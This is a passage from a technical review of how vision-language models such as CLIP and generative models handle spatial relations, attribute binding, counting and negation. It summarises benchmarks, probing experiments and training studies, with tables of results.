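Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model chose the right caption for both photographs in an opposite pair, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. Guessing would get 6.3% of these pairs right, but the two versions of CLIP got between 0.5% and 2%. A model that gives both photographs the same caption always fails the pair, and some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every image. Results on this test depend a good deal on the scoring rule, as a later section explains.

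Staging photographs by hand is slow. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize*, built scenes automatically for a test called SPEC. They used an image generator to draw single objects, cut the objects out, arranged them on a blank canvas, and used another model to fill in the background. The images in a set are meant to have the same background and differ in one respect, such as the size of a sheep. Like ShapeWorld's later versions, SPEC leaves gaps between categories. A small object covers at most 20% of the image, a medium one 40% to 60%, and a large one at least 80%.

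The next table gives the scores for choosing the right caption for an image. The last column shows how often CLIP could name an object in the same images when choosing from 80 categories.

| What varies | Chance | CLIP | Best of four models | CLIP naming an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one object | 33% | 43% | 43% | 92% |
| Which of two objects is larger | 33% | 34% | 34% | 95% |
| Position of one object in the image | 11% | 13% | 13% | 93% |
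| Position of one object relative to another | 25% | 28% | 31% | 90% |
| Whether an object is present | 50% | 58% | 58% | 84% |
| Number of objects, from one to nine | 11% | 25% | 37% | 84% |

Peng and colleagues say the models perform at chance level. That description fits the results for position and relative size, but not for counting, where the best model scored more than three times chance.

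The low scores on presence are surprising because the models can name the objects. The likely cause is the word "no". Given a caption and asked to choose between an image with a giraffe and one without, the models scored 50% to 52%. A model that ignores "no" would pick the image with the giraffe for both "there is a giraffe" and "there is no giraffe", and would score exactly 50%.

### Two levels of difficulty, not three

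The four tests support a simpler division than three levels of difficulty, with naming an object easiest, assigning attributes to two objects harder, and judging direction hardest.

Models easily named the objects in the rendered shapes and in SPEC, but they named the animals in *PUG* less reliably. Their accuracy on direction was close to chance in all four tests, although a few models did somewhat better on "top" and "bottom", and the best model on the staged photographs reached 48%.

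There is no good evidence that attributes are easier than direction once two objects are involved. Only Lewis and colleagues and *PUG* tested colours across two objects, and both reported scores about as poor as those for spatial relations. SPEC has no colour test, but CLIP's scores on size dropped similarly, from nine points above chance on the size of one object to one point above chance on which of two was larger. In ARO, CLIP scored higher on attributes than on "left" and "right", but a text-only model scored higher than CLIP on the same attribute captions.

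### Could unfamiliar images explain the failures?

CLIP learned from web images, few of which look like rendered scenes such as a grey cylinder on an empty floor. Its failures on these scenes might therefore have more to do with the style of the images than with language. Lewis and colleagues themselves suspect that more realistic images could give different results.

The single-object scores are evidence against part of this objection. If CLIP could not recognize rendered shapes, it would not pick "red cube" out of five captions more than 90% of the time. Peng and colleagues make the same argument from their naming scores.

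But recognising one object does not guarantee recognising two. SPEC's naming scores don't show whether a model recognises both, because they seem to give credit for naming either object: the chance level rises from 1.3% for images with one object to 2.5% for images with two. In *PUG*, adding a second animal made naming much less accurate, so some of the failures there could be failures to recognise the animals.

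The errors on rendered shapes are better evidence. In the images of a cylinder in front of a cube, CLIP always got the arrangement wrong but never chose a caption that named a missing shape, so it had recognised both shapes.

A model could also recognise unfamiliar-looking objects but fail to identify where they are. Testing this requires familiar images. Kamath and colleagues also selected photographs with a clear spatial relation from two existing collections and offered two opposite captions for each, such as "left" and "right". The same two versions of CLIP scored between 47% and 50%. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored at least 97%. This agrees with the ARO results for "left" and "right" in the previous section. If the models do just as badly on ordinary photographs, an unfamiliar style can't be the main reason they fail on direction.

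A control with the staged photographs is consistent with this. Kamath and colleagues edited 25 of the objects to be red, yellow, green or blue, and four CLIP-type models picked the right colour from four captions every time. Only one object's colour was in question, so the control shows that the models could recognise colours in these photographs but does not test binding. The best evidence on binding from photographs is still the CLIP models' poor scores on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes.

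Unfamiliar wording is harder to rule out. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions used to train open versions of CLIP, and found "to the left of" in a spatial sense in only about five captions per million. Even in those captions, "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture. The word "background" is far more common and appears in 0.84% of captions. When two of these models had to choose which of two objects was behind the other, they averaged 52% with captions that used "behind" and 67% with captions that used "in the background". The photographs were the same, so the models had some information about depth that the captions with "behind" did not reveal. Similarly, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reports that object information can be recovered from CLIP's image and text vectors separately, a puzzle discussed in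 the next section.

### Training on controlled scenes

If web captions rarely mention direction, and are ambiguous when they do, a generator could supply clear examples. *Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data* (Cascante-Bonilla, Shehada and colleagues, 2023) introduced SyViC, a training set of 767,738 image-caption pairs. A 3D simulator places up to eight objects and four moving human figures in a room or outdoor scene, and a simple grammar turns the record of the scene into a caption. The researchers gave the frames the visual style of real videos to make them look less artificial.

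After further training on these pairs, CLIP's average rose from 57% to 67% on ARO and from 66% to 70% on VL-CheckList. It lost less than a point on 21 ordinary image-recognition tasks. On Winoground, its group score rose only from 8% to 9.5%, or six more items out of 400, and the share of items on which it chose the right caption for both images fell from 31% to 30%.

Winoground is a more trustworthy test here than ARO or VL-CheckList, because a model can do well on those two without the image. Some of the gain on them may come from learning what a sensible caption looks like.

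Results from *PUG* strengthen this suspicion. *PUG* introduces a separate training set of about 250,000 images, in which some captions state that one object is to the left or right of another. Training CLIP on this set raised its ARO average by eight points but did not improve its performance on "left" and "right" in *PUG*'s own animal scenes.

| Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
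| SyViC | ARO, average | 57.2% | 67.1% |
| SyViC | Winoground, group score | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| PUG training set | ARO, average | 57.3% | 65.4% |
| PUG training set | One animal, left or right | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| PUG training set | Two animals, left or right | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| SPEC training images | SPEC, relative position | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| SPEC training images | EqBen, group score | 10.1% | 11.7% |

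The training objective may be part of the reason. As the previous section explained, CLIP can match most images to their captions using the objects alone, and clean captions about direction do not change that unless the same batch includes the opposite caption. Peng and colleagues therefore put whole sets of near-identical images and captions into each batch. CLIP's score on SPEC, whose test images came from the same process as the training images, then rose by nearly 20 points.

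On EqBen, a separate test of small changes in images, the group score rose by only 1.6 points, and further training on ordinary web pairs alone had raised it by one point. So very little of what the model learned about SPEC's images helped with images made differently. Training on the controlled sets alone gave higher SPEC scores but lowered average accuracy on nine ordinary tasks from 67.5% to 62.4%. Mixing in web pairs avoided that loss.

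Training on real photographs does not solve the transfer problem. When Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on 300,000 examples from the two photograph collections they had used for testing, its score rose about 15 points on new images from those collections but fell from 31% to 27% on the staged photographs. They also tried training on four million web images whose captions contained prepositions, pairing each caption with a false version that reversed the preposition. The model learned to narrow the options to those two captions but not to choose between them.

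The training results of Lewis and colleagues are poor evidence that training cannot teach binding. After training on two-object scenes, CLIP scored 87% on the training combinations but 0.25% on the withheld ones. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but a score so far below chance suggests a more specific cause, the same leak that affected Kuhnle's withheld combinations. A training image with a red sphere and a yellow cube would produce the withheld combination "red cube" as a false option. Unless the researchers filtered out such options, the model could learn to reject the phrase. The relational test has the same weakness, and the trained model scored zero on its withheld arrangements.

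Controlled scenes can also teach a model things that are untrue of the world. Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues got their best results without randomising the colours of objects. With random colours, the model scored 66.0% on VL-CheckList's attribute tests, compared with 70.4% without them and 67.5% for CLIP before any extra training. The researchers suspect that strange colours contradicted what CLIP had already learned about real objects. An object in an unusual colour, such as a blue banana, is useful in a test because a model can't predict the colour from the object, but it may be a bad training example for the same reason.

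### Generated variations on real photographs

Li and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*, based their generated images on 82,783 real photographs with five captions each. For each caption, a language model wrote one small edit that made it false and another that kept its meaning. An image generator then drew a picture for each new caption, using features of the original photograph to keep the rest of the scene similar.

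Both steps can introduce errors, so the method ignores a comparison if the match labeled wrong scores well above the one labeled right, since the label may be mistaken. But this rule cannot distinguish a bad label from a caption that the model has badly misunderstood, so it may also discard some of the most useful examples.

The fairest comparison is with a version of CLIP that had further training on the same photographs and their ordinary captions:

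| Test | CLIP | Trained on photographs only | With generated captions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations and attributes | 61% | 64% | 77% |
| VL-CheckList | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| SugarCrepe, all captions | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 62% | 68% | 79% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 65% | 72% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe++, all captions | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| SugarCrepe++, replaced relations | 56% | 56% | 52% |

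These gains are more convincing than SyViC's because they include about ten points on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, which its designers had balanced against two text-only models. The ARO result is weaker evidence, partly because Li and Li used a small sample of ARO to choose their training settings.

SugarCrepe++ adds a second true caption with different wording, much like the hard positives in the previous section. On this test, the method scored only four points higher overall than ordinary training, and its accuracy on replaced relations fell by four points. In a simpler version of the method, leaving out the true edits lowered the SugarCrepe++ average from 66% to 58%. This supports the earlier explanation that models trained only on false edits learn to penalise any edit.

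Most of the improvement came from the captions. Averaged over the four tests, adding generated captions to the photographs raised the score from 69.3% to 74.0%. Adding generated images without the new captions raised it to only 69.8%, and using both gave 74.5%. Li and Li suspect that visible flaws in the generated images limited their value. The choice of tests may also matter, since all four pair a single image with several captions and none measures whether the model can tell two similar images apart.

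## 2024 to 2026: Why models attach attributes and directions to the wrong objects

CLIP can detect a cube, a sphere, something red and something yellow in a picture and still choose the caption with the colours swapped. The behavioural tests in the previous section don't show where this error arises. The image encoder might never record which colour belongs to which shape, or might lose that information when it compresses the image into one vector. The image and caption vectors might both contain the information, but in forms that don't match. Generative vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, make similar mistakes without comparing two vectors, so they may need a separate explanation.

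### Can one vector hold the pairing?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, blame the similarity score itself. They assume perfect encoders that can give each image and caption the best possible vector of length 1, and ask whether cosine similarity could then recognise objects, pair attributes with objects, represent positions and handle negation. They conclude that if cosine similarity recognises objects correctly, it must fail at the other three.

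Their argument about attributes has two steps:

1. An image of a square and a circle should be close to the vectors for "square" and "circle" and far from those for all other objects. If the object vectors point in such varied directions that they roughly cancel out when added together, the best direction for the image is square + circle.
2. An image of a red square should stay close to other squares but be nearer to "red" than they are. Kang and colleagues therefore write it as (1 − δ) · square + p · red, where δ is small. The value of p depends only on how similar squares are to "red" in the first place. If circles are equally similar to it, a red circle is (1 − δ) · circle + p · red, with the same p.

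Up to a scaling factor, a red square and a blue circle together give

(1 − δ)(square + circle) + p · red + q · blue

and a blue square and a red circle give exactly the same vector. A toy version with one entry per word shows why:

| | red | blue | square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **sum** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
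| red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **sum** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a similar argument about negation, the conditions push the vector for "not a square" to the exact opposite of the vector for "square". Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a square" and "not a circle" would be no more alike than "square" and "circle", even though both negated descriptions are true of most pictures.

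The weak point in the argument about attributes is the assumption that "red" shifts squares and circles in the same direction. Suppose the toy vectors had four more entries, one for each pairing:

| | red | blue | square | circle | red square | red circle | blue square | blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

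The cosine similarity of the two scenes is now 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 1. Each scene is still the sum of its objects, and every colour and shape can still be recognised from the score. ShapeWorld's seven colours and eight shapes would need 71 entries, and the embeddings of even the smaller CLIP models have 512.

A vocabulary of thousands of nouns would need far too many entries, but more compact codes exist. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, restates the conditions and proves that unit vectors can satisfy them. One way to satisfy them is to give every colour and shape a random list of +1s and −1s and represent a pairing by multiplying its two lists entry by entry. Any proof that dual encoders cannot bind therefore requires a further assumption.

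### Binding within each encoder

If CLIP gave the two scenes the same vector, no classifier trained on its vectors could tell them apart. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this with linear probes, which are classifiers that use weighted sums of a vector's entries. They left CLIP unchanged and trained each probe to predict the colour of one kind of object, using separate probes for images and captions. For example, the cube probe should output "red" for the vector of "blue cylinder and red cube".

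On CLEVR-style scenes with two objects, the probes chose the right one of eight colours 96% of the time using image vectors and 100% of the time using caption vectors. On a new version of the *PUG* animal scenes, in which colour no longer depends on position, they scored 95% and 100%. But when CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it scored only 58% on the CLEVR-style scenes and 50% on the animals.

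The 12.5% chance level is too low a baseline for judging the probes. A vector that only listed the colours in a CLEVR-style scene would let a probe score about 56%, because it would narrow the choice to two colours, or to one if both objects were the same colour. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the colours, and probes on these scored 66% from images and 85% from captions. The caption score is surprisingly high, probably because text networks retain some word order even when their training doesn't require it. CLIP's image result is therefore better evidence than its caption result that it learned to bind colours to objects.

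They also tested whether a linear classifier could use CLIP's image vectors to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, but matching the same images to captions did no better than chance.

If both encoders record the pairing in different forms, converting one form into the other should help. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix A to do this, so that the score became

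image · (A × caption)

They left the encoders frozen and included captions with swapped words in the training.

| Test (chance 50%) | CLIP | With the matrix | Encoders retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-style scenes | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Animals | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% | 75% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 81% |

The results on generated scenes are hard to reconcile with the claim that swapped colours produce the same vector. The ARO results are less convincing because the matrix scored only 59% on ARO's relations when trained without swapped captions, which is lower than CLIP itself. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which captions are plausible.

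These experiments also do not show that CLIP can bind new combinations of attributes and objects. Koishigarina and colleagues withheld whole scenes from training, such as a red cube with a blue sphere. But nothing in training would lead a probe to answer "red" for a cube unless the training scenes included red cubes, so the high scores imply that red cubes had appeared in training alongside other objects.

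### What the training rewards

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* suggests why CLIP's image and text encoders can each record which attribute belongs to which object and still produce vectors that don't match. CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, as Kang and colleagues assumed. Such sums account for 90% to 92% of the variation among caption vectors and 75% to 84% of the variation among vectors for images of animals. But a small network could not learn the rule that turns a colour and a shape into an object vector. CLIP seems to have largely memorised the objects, so its two encoders probably share no rule that would make their vectors match for an unfamiliar object.

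The same study also trained small dual encoders from scratch on generated scenes. With enough different combinations of colour and shape in training, the encoders learned to bind new ones by multiplying the contributions of the two attributes, as in the compact code above. This is good evidence that having one vector per image is not the obstacle to binding.

Lo blames the training objective and calculates how little it rewards binding. Suppose that each image comes with its own caption and one false one, and let π be the chance that the false caption has the same words in a different pairing. Ignoring the pairing then raises the loss by at most

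π log 2

plus a term that is tiny if other false captions are easy to reject. If π is one in 10,000, the bound is about 0.00007. Preferring the swapped caption every time would cost little more, which may help explain why models sometimes do worse than guessing.

Lo also measured how far apart 18 models place a caption and its colour-swapped version. The distance was only 25% to 35% of the maximum possible without changing how close either caption is to a neutral list of the same words. NegCLIP, which was trained on swapped captions, came closest to that maximum.

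### Directions may be a different problem

Most of this evidence concerns colours. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares CLIP's caption vectors with plain word counts by training the same kind of probe on each and testing it on edited captions. For spatial relations, word counts scored 0.359 and CLIP only 0.040. On a stricter version of the data, CLIP beat word counts on colour, but on relations it still scored only about a fifth as much as word counts. CLIP's text encoder apparently loses much of the information about direction in the words, and a matrix applied afterwards could not restore it.

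This may explain why Kang and colleagues had little success with repairs that kept the single vectors. On Kamath and colleagues' staged photographs, where guessing scores 25%, CLIP scored 30.5%. Further training on generated scenes lowered its score to 25.5%, and a small network trained to score the two vectors reached 25.4%. Kang and colleagues took this as confirmation that such repairs cannot work. The results are weak evidence for that, since the training used only about 20,000 examples, but they fit the finding that the caption vector retains little information about direction.

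Their own method compares each word of the caption with each patch of the image, and a small network detects patterns in the map of similarities. They replace the rows for words such as "left of" with fixed random values, because CLIP's values for them seemed to be mostly noise. After training on generated scenes, this method scored 62.6% on the staged photographs, or 48.6% without the replacement. The image patches evidently contain usable information about position. On Lewis and colleagues' two-object colour test, the same version scored only 31%, up from 20% for CLIP.

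### Objects that share features

The limits on cosine similarity and the mismatch between vectors apply directly only to dual encoders. A generative model receives a separate vector for each part of the image, called an image token, and can use any of them as it generates text. It may still inherit faults from its image encoder, but the encoder is not always the cause of its errors. For example, LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's encoder and did poorly at searching for a target such as a red sphere, although a linear classifier could find the sphere from CLIP's single image vector.

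In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) propose that objects interfere with each other. People who only glance at a green square and a red circle sometimes report a red square. On one account, this happens because the brain uses the same resources to represent red wherever it appears, so it must attend to objects one at a time to avoid mixing up their features.

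Four of the best models of 2024 (GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) were perfect at spotting a green circle among red circles, even with 50 distractors. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they scored about 90% with five objects and much lower with more. The number of objects alone therefore cannot explain the errors.

Another experiment varied how many features the objects shared. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green circle, a green square and a blue circle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a blue square. Replacing the green square with a red one breaks the triplet, because no two of the objects then have the same colour.

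The models had to list every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 rendered ones. They made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects. But the measure includes every kind of error, and scenes with many triplets also have fewer distinct colours and shapes. A model might skip one of several similar objects without mixing up any features. In the counting experiment, accuracy was lowest when all the objects were identical and no features could be mixed up. A better test of binding would count only the reported objects that wrongly combine features from the scene.

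When Campbell and colleagues split up the image and showed GPT-4v each pair of objects separately, its accuracy at naming all their features rose from 85% to 100%. That fits the interference account, although separate images may also give the model more detail about each object.

Campbell and colleagues argue that these errors are a sign of composition. A model with a dedicated representation for every pairing of colour and shape would not mix them up, so the models must represent colours and shapes separately. Campbell and colleagues also warn that more training on crowded scenes might fix the errors only by creating dedicated representations, which would make the models worse at generalising to new pairings. The small dual encoders trained from scratch are evidence against this trade-off, because they learned to bind and also generalised.

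### How a generative model finds the square on the left

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that generative models keep objects apart with a kind of position label that doesn't depend on what the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of these labels. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) then investigated where in the model the labels come from.

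Their generated scenes have three items of equal size in a row or a column. The items are coloured squares in the Squares set, different coloured shapes in Shapes, and pictures of things such as a hat or a key in Objects. The model has to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

Cui and colleagues ran a model on two inputs, copied some of its internal values from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Tracing a change to one cause requires pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, and pairs of photographs rarely do.

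One experiment copied the model's internal values at the last word of the prompt from a second input into its run on the original. The two inputs had different colours and asked about different directions, so copying a position would give a different answer from copying a colour. Suppose the original image shows a red, a green and a blue square, and the answer is "red". The second input asks for the square on the right, which is black. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying from any layer up to 19 left the answer at "red". Copying from layers 20 to 22 changed it to "blue", the colour of the third square in the original image, and copying from later layers changed it to "black". The model therefore identifies the position before it retrieves the colour.

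In the next experiment, Cui and colleagues used a second image with the outer two squares swapped. They replaced the first image's tokens for the red square on the left with the second image's tokens for the red square on the right, and did the same for the blue squares. This kept the colours in place but transferred position information from the opposite side. The answer changed from "red" to "blue" only when they also copied the strip of background above and below each square. The image encoder had evidently spread position information well beyond the objects, and the language model was using it.

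They then looked for a second mechanism by removing that information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of the same square alone in the centre of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty background. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on Squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Copying the squares' tokens alone now switched the answer, but only in the middle layers, so the language model had computed its own ordering of the squares.

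Four of the five models tested relied mainly on information from the image encoder. The exception, Pixtral-12B, seems to depend on the language model's own mechanism and scored only 55% on Squares.

For photographs, Cui and colleagues tested a prediction. If some errors occur because the encoder's position signal is too weak, strengthening the signal should correct them. They trained probes to read an object's position from its tokens. They then took photographs for which the model had confused left with right or above with below, and added the probes' directions to every image token. The corrections depended on how they chose the strength of this change:

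| How they chose the strength | Gemma-3-4b, failures corrected | With random directions | Qwen2-VL-2B, failures corrected | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each photograph | 40% | 10% | 55% | 13% |
| Best single value for all | 27% | 8% | 43% | 13% |
| Best value on other photographs | 24% | 11% | 35% | 17% |

The last row combines their results for the two pairs of directions. It is the fairest test, but it covers only 62 failures for Gemma and 52 for Qwen. The staged photographs provide stronger evidence. Among failures not used to choose the strength, the probes' directions corrected 58% of Gemma's and 45% of Qwen's, while random directions corrected 13% and 0%.

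Every token receives the same addition, so the addition carries no information about which object is on the left. It may make the model rely more on position information it already has, or it may just favour one answer. Cui and colleagues note that the correct answer was "on" in 53 of Gemma's 55 failures involving "on" and "under", so that part of the test mostly covers one answer.

A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, made few errors that needed correcting. It answered 434 of the 440 items about ordinary photographs correctly, and an item counted as correct only if the model was right with the answer options in both orders.

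### An experiment to separate the explanations

Cui and colleagues used three items that never share a colour, so their scenes cannot produce the mix-ups that feature triplets are meant to cause. Their account of how models find a position may be right and still not explain the errors in crowded scenes.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares a probe that can select part of an image with one that receives a summary of the whole. If only the selective probe finds the right combination of features, the encoder recorded that combination but the other probe could not recover it from the summary. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) similarly measures binding information in the summary token and in the full set of image tokens.

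A fuller experiment would give a dual encoder and a generative model the same image encoder and test both on the same generated scenes. It would vary how many features the objects share while keeping the number of objects fixed, and test directions as well as colours. It would also keep some pairings, such as red squares, out of the training images and captions, including false captions.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
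|---|---|
| Probes cannot read the pairing even from the separate image tokens. | The image encoder never records it. |
| Probes can read it from the tokens but not from the single image vector. | Compressing the image loses it. |
| Probes can read it from both the image and caption vectors, and a matrix repairs the score even for new pairings. | The two vectors record it in different forms. |
| The matrix repairs the score only for familiar pairings. | The encoders have memorised objects separately. |
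| Probes can read it from the tokens, but the generative model makes more errors as objects share more features. | Features interfere inside the language model. |

Testing Lo's explanation would require training several dual encoders with the same architecture and vector size that differ only in how often a batch includes the swapped caption. If the explanation is right, the models trained with that caption more often should attach attributes and directions to the right objects more reliably.

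## 2025 to 2026: Changing one thing in both image and caption

A program like ShapeWorld can move one square without changing the rest of the scene, because it draws the scene from a list of objects. Testers who used photographs had much less control. The two photographs in a Winoground item, for example, often show different places and objects. By 2025, image generators could draw a convincing market stall from a written description, and image editors could turn one red tin on that stall blue while leaving the rest almost unchanged. Testers could now change one thing in a natural-looking picture and make the same change in its caption.

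ShapeWorld and CLEVR draw each scene from a list of objects and coordinates, so they could skip checking each picture against its text. An image generator works from a sentence and may draw a blue cup when the sentence asks for a red one, so each picture needs checking against its caption.

### Plain and realistic versions of the same scene

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) uses software both to generate images and to check them. Each item starts with two or three everyday objects and their colours or positions. A template turns these into a plain caption, such as "a monitor to the left of a bicycle on a white background". A language model, Gemma 3, also writes a version that puts the same objects in a realistic place, such as a photography studio. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws a picture for each caption. A detection program then counts the objects, Gemma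 answers questions about their colours or positions, and the software discards any picture that fails a check.

Most of the generated pictures were discarded. Only 3,074 usable pictures remained from 100,000 plain captions with three coloured objects, so the generator apparently has binding problems too. The full set still has 175,221 pictures, and people agreed with the automatic checks at least 94% of the time. But the set contains few examples of things the generator draws badly, such as one object under another.

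Models then choose the true caption from a list. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the swap test has one false caption, "a blue cube and a red sphere". The "confusion" test adds captions that repeat an object or a colour, such as "a red cube and a red sphere", for a total of 15 false captions. Under the researchers' formula, those 15 include "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is true. People scored at least 95% on this test, so the final version probably leaves that caption out.

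The table gives scores for two objects. SigLIP 2 is a newer dual encoder than CLIP, and InternVL3 is a generative model.

| Test | Chance | CLIP B/16 | SigLIP 2 Giant | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, plain scene, swap | 50% | 57% | 74% | 90% |
| Colour, plain scene, confusion | 6% | 35% | 54% | 75% |
| Colour, realistic scene, swap | 50% | 61% | 75% | 90% |
| Colour, realistic scene, confusion | 6% | 27% | 44% | 72% |
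| Position, plain scene, swap | 50% | 54% | 57% | 83% |
| Position, plain scene, confusion | 25% | 53% | 57% | 73% |
| Position, realistic scene, swap | 50% | 62% | 76% | 88% |
| Position, realistic scene, confusion | 25% | 56% | 73% | 74% |

Sbrolli and colleagues conclude from the lower confusion scores that models favour repetitive captions, in addition to having trouble with swaps. A lower score among 16 captions than between two proves little by itself. But the 16 include the swapped caption, so the difference between the two scores is the share of pictures for which a model preferred the correct caption to the swapped one but chose another wrong caption. For CLIP, that share is 22% on colours in plain scenes, which supports the researchers' conclusion, but only about 1% on positions in plain scenes. In the position test, CLIP evidently detected two different objects but was little better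 than chance at identifying which was where.

With three coloured objects, the 20 CLIP and SigLIP models in the main comparison scored about 20% or less on the swap test, where guessing scores 17%. Versions of CLIP with extra training on false captions reached at most 25%. InternVL3 scored over 80%.

To find out whether realistic scenes help, Sbrolli and colleagues compared results on the pictures where both versions had passed the checks. With realistic scenes, SigLIP 2 Giant's score rose from 61% to 75% on swapped positions but fell from 72% to 69% on swapped colours and from 52% to 42% on the colour confusion test. They suggest that a realistic setting gives useful clues about space but adds distracting colours. That is plausible, but the realistic version also changes the wording, so the comparison can't show whether the picture or the wording mattered.

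### Single facts and full captions

A model may reject a long caption because it fails to recognise one object, or because it recognises everything but loses track of it in the sentence. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, tried to separate these causes with a test called SCoDA. They went back to photographs and changed only the captions, altering one object, attribute or relation at a time.

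Suppose the full caption mentions a dark brown sofa in a living room. The false version replaces "sofa" with "chair". A second question uses the same replacement in a short caption that mentions only the sofa. Recognition is the share of short captions on which the model chooses correctly. The integration gap is

1 − (score on full captions / score on short captions)

so a positive gap means that the full caption makes the same choice harder.

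| Model | Recognition | Integration gap | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 69.5% | 2.3% | 81.0% |
| NegCLIP | 72.8% | 3.0% | 85.0% |
| CE-CLIP | 72.6% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| CLIC | 70.8% | −0.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8% | 0.2% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90.4% | 1.6% | 94.3% |

CE-CLIP and CLIC are versions of CLIP trained further on altered captions. CE-CLIP gained the most on SugarCrepe, but its integration gap is wider than CLIP's. CLIC, which was trained on true as well as false alterations, gained less and closed the gap. Two models can therefore improve on the same benchmark for different reasons.

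The gaps are small, though. CLIP gets about 30% of the short captions wrong, and its accuracy is less than two points lower on the full ones. That drop is about 8% of its accuracy above the 50% chance level. SCoDA does not test the hardest part of composition, so these small gaps do not show that composition is only a minor problem. Gandhi and colleagues removed any replacement that was already listed for the photograph. A model can therefore reject "chair" by detecting that the photograph contains no chair, which requires no binding.

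They also found that lengthening a caption with more objects made replaced objects harder to detect, and lengthening it with more attributes did the same for replaced attributes. Adding words of another type had little effect. Generative models handled extra objects better than dual encoders did, but still had trouble with extra attributes.

### One edit to the picture and one to the caption

Delisle and Perona's *CompoSET* (2026) changed the picture as well as the caption. It has 80 invented scenes, such as a display cart in a sculpture garden, and 1,776 edited versions of them, about 22 per scene. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scene descriptions and proposed the edits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the scenes, then redrew them with one change at a time.

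One of the two researchers reviewed all 2,287 attempts and rejected 511. In an audit of 300 accepted pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged possible unintended changes. The researchers checked only the flagged pairs and confirmed two changes, so there could be more. Even so, editing controls the differences between images far better than collecting photographs separately. On average, 8% of the pixels differ between an original and its edited version, compared with about 97% between the two photographs in a Winoground item.

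Of the 16 types of edit, twelve change one thing, such as a colour, a material, a number of objects, a position or a pose. The other four swap colours, materials, positions or roles between two things. A model can tell "a red metal tin" from "a blue metal tin" by detecting the colour. If the two captions instead describe a tin beside a bottle, one red and one blue, and differ only in which is which, the model has to bind each colour to its object, because both pictures contain both colours and both objects.

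Each item has two images and two captions, so a dual encoder produces four match scores. The two correct pairings have scores a and d, and the two incorrect pairings have scores b and c.

| | Original caption | Edited caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | a | c |
| Edited image | b | d |

Each image must match its own caption better than the other caption, so a > c and d > b. Each caption must also match its own image better than the other image, so a > b and d > c. The group score is the share of items on which all four conditions hold, which means a and d are the two highest of the four scores.

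If the scores are random, all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders are equally likely. An order succeeds if both correct pairings rank above both incorrect ones. The correct pairings can be arranged in two ways, and so can the incorrect ones, so four orders succeed. The chance level is therefore 4/24, or 1 in 6. This is higher than the 1 in 16 for four independent coin tosses because the four comparisons share the same scores.

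Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and all of them scored below 1 in 6. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, got 13.9%, and CLIP B/32 got 4.4%. The scores vary enormously by type of edit:

| Edit | CLIP B/32 | Best SigLIP 2 | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an action | 7.9% | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| Change a colour | 20.4% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| Change a material | 1.7% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Change the number of objects | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
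| Change a position | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Swap two colours | 2.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| Swap two materials | 0.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Swap two positions | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

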